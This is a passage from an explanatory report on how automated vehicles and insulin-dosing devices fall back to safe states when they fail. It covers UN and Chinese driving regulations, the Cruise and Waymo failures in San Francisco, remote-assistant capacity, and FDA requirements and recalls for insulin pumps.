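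The requirements are weakest for severe failures, such as the loss of an essential control unit. The car may then start the manoeuvre immediately. The regulation allows for the possibility that the system can no longer meet its requirements, but the system must still aim to enable a safe handover. Severe failures are by definition very unlikely, so the regulation relies partly on their being rare.

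Much of this recovery path is easy to test. A tester can sit in the driver's seat, ignore the request, and measure when the warning strengthens, when the braking starts and where the car stops. The regulation also requires the system to recognise "all situations" in which it needs to hand back control, which is harder to test. The manufacturer declares the types of situation, and a track test can cover only a sample of them. If a car fails to detect road works, for example, it issues no request and the ten-second clock does not start.

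### Vehicles without a fallback driver

In June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted two broader rules, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

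Two texts exist because countries approve vehicles differently. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which authorities approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers sell it. The global regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation 185 is still a draft, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and enter into force that day, except for countries that have objected.

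Global Technical Regulation 26 does not bind anyone until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that signatories to the 1998 agreement are expected to begin that process, and that a country that decides it can't adopt the text must give written notice of the reason. The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States "almost certainly will not" adopt the regulation, but expects it to influence American regulators and manufacturers anyway.

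The new rules distinguish driving features that need a fallback user from those that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a feature with a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition. The EU's 2022 text called the equivalent state a minimal risk condition and defined it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A feature without a fallback user must be able to reach this state without anyone taking the wheel, though remote staff might help.

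Negotiators are still working on the details of the handover. In papers for an October 2026 meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that warnings grow stronger when the user is not re-engaging, and that the vehicle give up control gradually and be able to increase it again if the handover is going badly. They would also require a feature with a fallback user to go to a mitigated risk condition when there is too little time for a handover. Regulation 157 already deals with several of these points for motorway driving, so the new rules seem to have lost some precision because of their wider scope.

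The new rules centre on a safety case, in which the manufacturer has to show through claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. According to Sidley, the evidence would come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and authorities would assess whether the simulations are credible and could demand demonstrations or further tests. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system. After release, it must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. A recorder in each vehicle stores data about the automated driving.

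UN News reports that, under the global regulation, an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. The regulation does not set numerical limits for performance. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to compare the vehicle with a human driver and does not presume that any approach is better.

This flexibility is practical because a slow shuttle on a private site can usually stop where it is, while a lorry on a motorway may need to reach the next exit, and a single time limit would suit neither. But it also lets the manufacturer propose both the recovery path and the evidence that it works, so the approval authority needs enough expertise to find the failures that the manufacturer left out.

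### Where the vehicle may stop

A vehicle can reach a mitigated risk condition and still be in danger. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over, and in 2025 Waymo vehicles blocked streets there during a power cut. The negotiators could not agree on how closely to regulate where a vehicle stops.

The rules specify when a vehicle must reach the condition, but not how it gets there or where it should stop, according to guidance proposed for the July 2026 meeting and summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the proposal, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in the current lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space. These places carry very different risks, since other drivers may have only seconds to notice a car stopped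 in a motorway lane at night.

In April 2026, SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, noted in *ADS* (2026) that manufacturers must report a failure to reach the condition when it is needed, but that the regulation does not require a report when a vehicle reaches it in an unsafe place. The regulation does not define an unsafe stop location. It also does not require a report under this heading if the vehicle comes into conflict with other traffic on the way to the stop.

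On the same day, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed guidance requiring features with and without a fallback user to aim to stop in a safe, lawful place after leaving the conditions they were designed for. SAE was therefore not arguing that any stopping place would do. The disagreement was partly about what the adopted wording could support.

By July the group preparing the guidance had removed its provisions on the chosen stop location. An example of failure in the revised text is a vehicle that does not reach a safe state in the way its manufacturer described in the safety case. The group postponed the question of stops that contribute to a collision before the vehicle moves away. In September, Canada proposed replacing "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions" and requiring the vehicle to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it. The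 United Kingdom listed open questions about the definition, how to assess the risk, and what should happen after the stop.

The reporting rule could make a fallback look safer than it is. Suppose a fleet attempts 1,000 fallback stops. Two vehicles fail to stop as planned, and another 30 stop where other traffic could easily hit them. If the manufacturer counts only the first two as failures, the probability *q* that recovery fails is 0.2%. If it also counts the unsafe stops, *q* is 3.2%. A collision might still have to be reported as a safety-relevant event, but a dangerous stop without a collision could go unreported.

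China has set more specific rules in GB 44721:2026, its mandatory standard for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard appeared on 30 July 2026 and will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. If a fallback user does not take over, the vehicle must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may aim to stop in its current lane if a severe failure makes the roadside stop unsafe. A vehicle that drives without a fallback user must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

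This gives a tester something concrete to check. If a vehicle loses one camera but can still steer, brake and detect the hard shoulder, stopping in the middle lane would be hard to defend under the Chinese standard. Under the UN guidance, the tester would first have to find out what the manufacturer had promised. The Chinese standard still requires judgement about which failures are severe enough to justify stopping in the lane.

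After a fallback stop, the EU's 2022 rules also let an operator, on board or remote, ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whatever capability it had left. The automated system still did the driving. This kind of recovery has two stages, the stop and the move, and a test would have to include the move to show that the vehicle could clear the road. The European Commission has since amended these rules, partly to align their definitions with the UN framework.

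### What an approval authority can test

Regulation 157 comes close to making demonstrated fallback a condition for deployment. The manufacturer must demonstrate the handover and the stop to a technical service, the body that carries out approval tests. The service inspects the company's safety approach and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. If the vehicle does not meet the requirements, the authority can refuse approval. The regulation covers a narrow function on a restricted set of roads, which is probably why the regulators could make it so exact.

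Countries that apply Regulation 185 will also require approval before deployment, but the authority will judge a different kind of evidence. According to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An authority could refuse approval because the argument for a fallback was weak, but two authorities might reasonably disagree about the same argument.

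The assessment rules also have gaps. A British paper of September 2026 lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. It sets out options to keep, align, simplify or remove that part of the regulation. The vehicle forum expects to adopt the guidance document in March 2027, about two months after the regulation could enter into force. Drafts of the next round of amendments are not due until January 2029. The first manufacturers to apply may therefore have to agree with their authority on what counts as adequate evidence of a working fallback.

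The United States has no equivalent federal approval that regulators could refuse. NHTSA has started to update its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until the end of July 2027. Even if one manufacturer followed the UN rules and put excellent evidence of its fallback in a safety case, the global regulation would not keep a competitor without such evidence off American roads.

Even a willing authority faces the same limits of testing as a plant that drills its crew. To support a claim that at most one fallback stop in a thousand fails, it would need about 3,000 stops without a failure. Simulation can supply that many stops cheaply, so the simulator's credibility matters a great deal. If it does not reproduce the glare that blinds a real camera, thousands of successful runs are little evidence that the vehicle can stop safely in glare.

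Most fallback tests also begin with a failure that the tester has chosen and the vehicle can detect. For perception errors, a more useful test would not signal the fault to the vehicle. Testers could put an unfamiliar object on a track, or replay road data in which an earlier model missed something, and record whether the system detected that it needed a fallback. They could then measure separately how often the vehicle starts its fallback when it should and how often the fallback works once it starts. Suppose the vehicle recognises 90% of the situations that need a fallback and then completes 99% of the stops. It recovers in about 89% of cases. Perfecting the stop would raise that only to 90%, because nearly all the failures occur when the fallback never starts.

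End-to-end driving systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to the driving decision, may make this harder. Japan has proposed reviewing how the UN rules should treat them, because it is difficult to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. There may be no separate list of detected objects for a monitor to check. If the same model also plans the emergency stop, whatever made it fail in normal driving could make it fail again during the fallback. An authority would have good reason to ask for a second way of stopping the vehicle that does not depend on that model.

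Some fallbacks also depend on people and networks outside the vehicle. The United Kingdom has proposed separate definitions for remotely disabling a vehicle, monitoring a fleet, advising a vehicle and driving it remotely. It has also suggested that negotiators consider requirements for how a vehicle behaves when it expects remote help and none arrives. A track test with a working phone connection and an operator waiting for the call would not cover that case.

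## The Cruise and Waymo failures in San Francisco

A robotaxi may carry out its fallback alone or with help from remote staff, and both methods have failed in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across the city, and cars run by Waymo, a division of Alphabet, stopped at junctions where the lights were out and waited for remote staff to respond.

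### The Cruise crash

Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two into one timeline and drew safety lessons that neither firm had set out to find.

The empty robotaxi set off from a green light beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing against the signal on the far side of the junction. She walked across the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

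| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins another stop |
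| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop |

The car's movement after its first stop was a fallback. After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit and where the impact was on the car. The right response to this collision was an emergency stop, whereas after a less severe one the car would pull over to the outermost lane, clear of traffic, to reach a minimal risk condition.

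Exponent concluded that the car pulled over because its software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the tracking data placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but an error in its map made things worse by putting the edge of the lane in the wrong place.

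Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Cruise's fallback ran as designed but relied on an incorrect assessment of the situation, which is a functional insufficiency of the kind ISO 21448 covers. The car would probably have passed a track test that disabled a sensor and checked whether it pulled over. To expose the problem, testers would have had to run the car into a dummy, leave the dummy underneath, and see whether the car stayed still.

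A cruder check ended the dragging. The woman's body held back one rear wheel, and the difference between the wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state that required it to stop. The check worked without recognising a person, just as a pressure trip on a distillation column works without identifying why the pressure rose. It took about four seconds to act. Without it, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The car would then have reached its minimal risk condition, meaning stopped and stable, with the badly injured woman still under it.

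Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman points out that the robotaxi would have avoided it by braking as soon as the woman landed in its lane. The car had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing in front of it, because its software predicted she would be gone in time. Koopman thinks Exponent switches between comparing the car with an expert robot and with an ordinary driver, depending on which makes the car look better. But they agree about the second movement. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

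Cruise had remote assistance contractors in Arizona who could check the scene. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over, having waited only about a twentieth of a second. Koopman argues that after any collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff, and should not move until it has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. He suspects that Cruise's designers were under pressure to clear the road quickly, because critics had attacked the company when its stranded cars blocked traffic in earlier incidents.

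Cruise also handled the emergency badly. It had a playbook for serious incidents, but at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". The incident team first graded the crash as minor and took about two hours to upgrade it. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander. The remote contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the news did not spread through the company until a message went out at 3:45 the next morning.

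More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise met regulators later that day. The company played, or tried to play, a full video of the crash, but nobody pointed out the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in several meetings from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles. Quinn Emanuel did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators, but Smith says in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the company's dealings with the press became intentionally misleading at some point. He also criticises the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which hide even the number of cameras on the car. When regulators have to judge a fallback from the operator's own account, they have reason to ask for the raw data.

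### The Waymo blackout

The power cut began with a fire at a PG&E substation. It affected about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In uncertain cases, a car can request confirmation from a remote assistant that it may go. The assistant sends advice and does not take over the driving, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

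The arrangement worked for several hours, according to Waymo's January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides (Waymo, 2026). Some lights went out as early as noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and replies slowed. Cars waiting for a reply stayed where they were, some of them at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot.

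Accounts of the scale differ because some report the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo's filing shows that this figure refers to stops. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer between noon and 11 p.m. A total of 829 cars were in the affected area at some point during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. The count also includes stops in ordinary congestion, not just those at dark traffic lights.

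The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. People had to retrieve it after the rest, which is consistent with the city's count of at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of those crossings would have involved no long stop.

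At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, SFCTA reports. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the head of the Department of Emergency Management said that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. She also said that city crews had become a "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo knew of only two cars that first responders had moved. Its representatives would not tell the hearing how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, so it is unclear how many of the 1,593 stops lasted two minutes and how many lasted an hour.

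### How many operators a fleet needs

Waymo's fallback depended on a shared pool of people, so its success for any one car depended on how many other cars were asking. If *N* cars each make *r* requests an hour and each request takes *s* hours to handle, the average number of operators busy is

*N* × *r* × *s*.

If 1,000 cars each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds of an operator's time, the fleet keeps about eight operators busy. If a blackout causes each car to send a request every five minutes, the same fleet needs 100 operators.

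In a February post on remote assistance, Waymo (2026) said it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. If all 70 could attend to the 1,000 cars in the example, they could answer 8,400 requests an hour, so each car would get an answer every 7.1 minutes on average instead of every five. The car would spend the extra 2.1 minutes in the queue. At any moment, about 300 cars would be standing in the street waiting for an operator, and another 70 would be getting help. If half the agents were busy with other cities, the remaining 35 could give each car an answer only every 14.3 minutes. The wait would then exceed nine minutes, more than four times as long as with all 70 agents, and about 650 cars would be in the queue.

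The request rates here are invented, but they show why a fallback that works on one car may not work for a fleet. Tests of one car at a time would not have measured the queue of requests that forms when a blackout sends the same problem to every car at once. A tester who drove a single Waymo to a dark junction in November 2025 would probably have seen it stop, request help, get a prompt reply and cross safely. Getting the same result 300 times on separate days would have seemed to show that recovery fails less than one time in a hundred, but that estimate assumes that failures are independent, and in a blackout they are not.

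Waymo had operating evidence for its approach, which it says had worked in smaller outages. It had set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment and said only after the blackout that it was refining them to match its current scale. A load test could have revealed the limit without a blackout, by sending Waymo's remote staff thousands of simulated requests in an hour and recording how long the replies took.

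The recovery path also lacked a clear trigger. Waymo knew by about 3 p.m. that the outage was serious, because its own facilities had lost power and it had begun to call cars back. Nearly an hour then passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. An incident manager told the hearing that Waymo had not cancelled trips at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations safely. The company also found that PG&E's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic. Both are understandable reasons to wait, but a threshold set in advance, such as a limit on average reply time, would have spared staff that decision.

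It is cautious for a single car to wait at a junction where the traffic lights are out, but several hundred cars waiting at once can block the streets, just as shutdowns that are safe one at a time can overload a chemical plant's flare. The Cruise car still should have waited for a human after its crash, and it did not. Requiring every car to wait after a collision would normally put little load on the operators, because collisions are rare. Traffic light failures are also rare, but when a substation burns, every car in the area meets dark lights repeatedly.

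More remote assistants would not help if the cars could not reach them. A post published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School calls for emergency plans that cover lost communications as well as overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. An earthquake could cut the power and the phone network at the same time, and Waymo's cars would then need a safe way to leave an intersection without a reply from a remote assistant.

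### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there make fewer requests. This reduces *r* in the formula and is cheaper than hiring enough people to handle the largest surge in a decade. The risk is that a car will sometimes cross without requesting help when a person would have told it to wait.

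Waymo said at the March hearing that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It would not say when it would have more capacity. In its January filing, it argued that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its new rules.

Later events suggest that the problem was wider than blackouts. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in gridlock during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. Neither the software nor a remote assistant can make a car with a flat battery pull over. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city during a storm that November, after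 several cars got stuck on flooded streets. The blackout setting would not have helped in either case. Each time, conditions across an area stopped several cars at once, and the streets filled up before anyone could clear them.

### What regulators have done

San Francisco can question Waymo but can't regulate it, because that power belongs to the state. The California DMV approved new rules on 28 April 2026. They require a company to test with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles, before it can apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The company must also submit a structured safety case for its hardware, software and operations.

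This is a deployment gate, though the mileage is weak evidence of how a fleet would handle emergencies. At the average mileage of Waymo's cars, a fleet of 50 would cover 50,000 miles in less than six days, probably without encountering a citywide blackout. The safety case is more promising because it covers operations, so the DMV could use it to ask how many simultaneous requests the remote staff can handle.

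The rules also set time limits directly relevant to the events of December. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and that officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Sierra Daily News adds that the DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate such an order, and that the rules include new standards for remote staff. An official could test the 30-second limit with a phone call, but testing whether a company could meet it in a crisis would require dozens of calls while its staff were already busy.

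Federal action has been more limited. Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies about their remote operations. He then asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Meanwhile, Waymo has continued to grow. In August, California Public Utilities Commission staff approved its updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). A month earlier, San Francisco's mayor had asked for statewide standards on how robotaxis should operate during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

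After 13 incidents in April and May, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and kept them off freeways pending a software update, eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports. The DMV then took the strongest recent step, barring Waymo's cars from all California freeways from 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, without a collision or injury. The DMV said such incursions had kept happening despite corrective action. The ban lasts until Waymo fixes the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

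California therefore does require a company to show that it is ready to return after a failure, at least on some roads. The amount of evidence it should have to provide is still under discussion. In January the state commission asked whether a company with a suspended driverless permit should have to file a letter showing how it had resolved the problem. Waymo replied that the letter should be required only in unusual cases, and that staff could otherwise restore the permit themselves.

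### Crash rates and fallback failures

Neither failure shows that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's head of government relations for California told the March hearing that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The figure comes from the company, and any such comparison depends on how the analysts estimate the human crash rate on the same kinds of road. The estimate is also imprecise when crashes are few. If human drivers would have had 25 serious crashes over some distance and the robotaxis had three, the reduction would be 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 98%. Even the low end would be a large benefit. Cruise had much less data. It described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and one event in that distance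 is compatible with a true rate between one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million.

Crash rates leave out most of what went wrong in the blackout. If a stationary car delays an ambulance by 40 minutes, the delay does not count as a crash, even if the patient dies. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so crash data builds up quickly, but a citywide blackout may come only once in several years. A low crash rate over 100 million miles is therefore little evidence of how the fleet will behave after an earthquake.

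The safety figures should affect what a regulator demands. If robotaxis prevent most serious crashes, keeping them all off the road until their operator can handle blackouts perfectly could injure more people than it protects, because many passengers would travel with human drivers instead. Limiting the number of cars in service would do less harm. The DMV could let a company run as many cars as its remote staff and retrieval crews have handled in a realistic load test, and raise the limit when the company passes a larger test.

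## Fallback in medical devices

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and many wear a pump that adjusts their dose automatically. A robotaxi can usually end a failed trip by stopping, but a pump that stops for several hours endangers its wearer. For one common type of dosing software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore requires evidence before sale that treatment stays safe when the software loses contact with the sensor or the pump. This comes close to making demonstrated recoverability a condition of deployment, though recalls show that faults in the fallback still reach patients.

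### Losing the glucose signal

A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. The next readings show the effect, and the algorithm uses them to calculate the next dose. Between meals, the user needs a small, steady supply called basal insulin. Whether the algorithm uses a mathematical model of the body, a table of clinical rules or machine learning, it needs a fallback for missing readings.

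The signal can disappear because the sensor fails, the wireless link drops or a new sensor is warming up. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA clearance documents, describes the fallback in Omnipod 5, a pump system made by Insulet. After 20 minutes without sensor data, the system gives no more than the preprogrammed basal dose. It returns to full automation when a valid reading arrives. The clearance documents in FDA (2025) also describe a manual mode, in which the algorithm is off.

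The time limit matters because nobody can take insulin back out of the body. Suppose a user's preset rate is 1 unit an hour, and the algorithm is giving 3 units an hour to bring down high glucose when the signal disappears. If the pump keeps to the higher rate for *t* hours before switching, the extra insulin is

(3 − 1) × *t* units.

After 20 minutes, the extra insulin totals about 0.67 units. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by roughly 50 mg/dL, that amount lowers it by about 33 mg/dL, which is usually tolerable. After two hours, the extra insulin totals 4 units, enough to lower glucose from 250 to 50 mg/dL, a level that can cause confusion or a seizure.

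Stopping the pump instead would withhold 8 units over an eight-hour night and, by the same rough rule, raise glucose by about 400 mg/dL. Prolonged high glucose can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, which FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* describes as life-threatening without treatment. Delivering no insulin may be a safe state for an hour when glucose is falling, but not for a whole night.

The preset rate is a degraded form of treatment because it doesn't respond to meals, exercise or infections, so the user has to check their glucose another way and adjust the dose by hand. The rate can also become outdated while the automation is working well. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance on devices that adjust treatment using measurements from the body, warns that automatic changes in therapy can hide a patient's deterioration.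 If someone's insulin needs rose by half over a year, the algorithm might cover the difference, and the shortfall would appear only when the pump returned to the old rate.

### What companies must show before sale

The FDA requirement began with one product, Control-IQ, dosing software from Tandem Diabetes Care. When the agency authorised it in December 2019, it also created a category for similar products that work with separate sensors and pumps. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) put the conditions into federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356.

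A company must document how its product maintains safe therapy when communication with a connected device fails and when it resumes. Test results must show that the system properly handles and records critical events during the interruption, such as a dose command or a blocked tube. The company also needs a study showing that the intended users can operate the device safely. Software that doesn't meet these conditions falls outside the category and into class III, which requires full premarket approval.

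The regulation doesn't set a time limit or a maximum failure rate. FDA decides which measures are appropriate, so the 20 minutes in Omnipod 5 comes from that product's design. The agency also recognised that risks remained after testing. When it authorised Control-IQ, it warned that lost communication could still lead to incorrect insulin delivery, MobiHealthNews reported.

FDA's 2023 guidance covers a wider range of devices, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines, but it is not binding. It recommends that companies test all fallback modes and alarms, including during sensor dropouts and pump failures, and verify that users can carry out any task the fallback gives them. In one example, a device that loses its sensor alerts the user and continues the drug at a preset level. The screen should show why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received and how to fix the problem.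 Before automation resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise, a person who had injected insulin by hand could get a second dose for the same high reading.

The guidance relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for these controllers. The amended text, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), applies to neural networks as well as conventional algorithms and covers design, verification and validation. IEC acknowledges in the introduction that classical software validation methods may not ensure acceptable risk in every clinical condition. The standard lists fallback mode among the equipment specifications, so a company that follows it has to specify the fallback and check the controller against that specification. But it defines fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has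 *detected* a fault, so a sensor that reads steadily but wrongly might never trigger it.

IEC 60601-1-10 builds on ISO 14971, the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Under ISO 14971, a company must identify hazards, estimate the risks, introduce controls and verify that the controls work. If a preset insulin dose is one of the controls, the company must verify it too. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

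In the EU, Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation is binding. Its provisions on software and on powered devices that are not implants require "appropriate means" to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risks from a single fault. The company must put its test results in a technical file, and for an insulin pump an independent assessor, called a notified body, examines the evidence before sale. The annex does not specify a test that cuts off the sensor signal, so the assessor must judge whether the company chose the right faults to test. Of these rules, only the American regulation explicitly requires results from a lost-communication test before sale.

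### Testing the gap and the user

FDA's guidance describes a practical way to run such a test. Engineers connect the real device to a computer model of a patient, which absorbs the simulated insulin and returns glucose readings. They can then cut the signal repeatedly without hurting anyone. FDA also asks companies to check the patient model against independent data.

A February 2025 recall shows how specific test conditions have to be. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a fault in version 7.9 of the pump software when used with Control-IQ+, a later version of the dosing software. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of a gap in sensor data, the software misjudged the trend across the gap and could deliver too much or too little insulin. The record covers 85 Mobi pumps, and FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim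 X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers 63 t:slim X2 pumps with the same fault.

A test that cut the signal at a normal glucose level would not have found this fault. Engineers could test ten starting levels, ten finishing levels and six gap lengths in 600 combinations. At about an hour each, these would take 25 days on one pump or two and a half days on ten. That is a modest amount of testing for a company, and the regulation already requires it to show that therapy stays safe after a connection returns. The small number of affected pumps may mean that Tandem caught the fault early in the release. Tandem used the fallback to protect every affected user until it could correct the software, telling them to switch off Control-IQ+ and let the pump follow their programmed profile.

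The person who must take over is harder to test than the device. The t:slim X2 insulin pump is for people aged two and over, so the fallback may depend on a parent who is asleep in another room. FDA asks companies to consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. If the instructions rely on the user to notice a danger and step in, the company should provide test results showing that this is adequate protection. Volunteers in a laboratory are awake and expecting something to happen, but FDA notes that simulated use may not reveal mistakes caused by automation and that some companies may need to observe real use.

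Even a prepared user needs to receive the alert. In February 2025, the FDA warned that some people had not received or heard smartphone alerts from diabetes devices that they thought they had set up correctly, according to AONL (2025), an association of nurse leaders. Some of these cases may have contributed to serious harm, including death. An analysis of single faults could easily miss a silenced phone because no component has broken. The pump might detect the lost sensor, switch to the preset dose on time and send the alert, but a child's glucose could still rise until morning if no one hears it.

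### Alarms that stopped the insulin

Several recalls involved a safety check that stopped treatment unnecessarily. Some Tandem Mobi pumps falsely reported a blocked tube and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). FDA put the recall in its most serious class, as Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026) also records.

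When a tube is blocked, insulin already isn't reaching the body, so stopping the pump and sounding an alarm does little further harm. When the alarm is false, stopping the pump interrupts the treatment. An insulin pump therefore needs a much stricter limit on false shutdowns than a chemical plant does, especially since treatment resumes only when a person restarts it. Repeated false alarms also make users less likely to trust real ones. If a user has a real blockage every 100 days and a false alarm every 50, two-thirds of the alarms are false.

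The Mobi had a similar problem with its vibration motor, which gives alerts the user can feel. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice explains that the software could wrongly conclude that the motor had failed. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and cut its connections to the glucose sensor and the phone app. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by 4 November 2025. RecallCheck, which republishes FDA data, lists 17,745 pumps in the recall.

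Continuing the Mobi's preset dose while sounding the alarm would probably have been safer than stopping both the insulin and the glucose readings, at least until the user could find another way to take insulin. Stopping may be reasonable for a pump that can't warn its user, since a later fault could go unnoticed, but the Mobi also had audible alerts.

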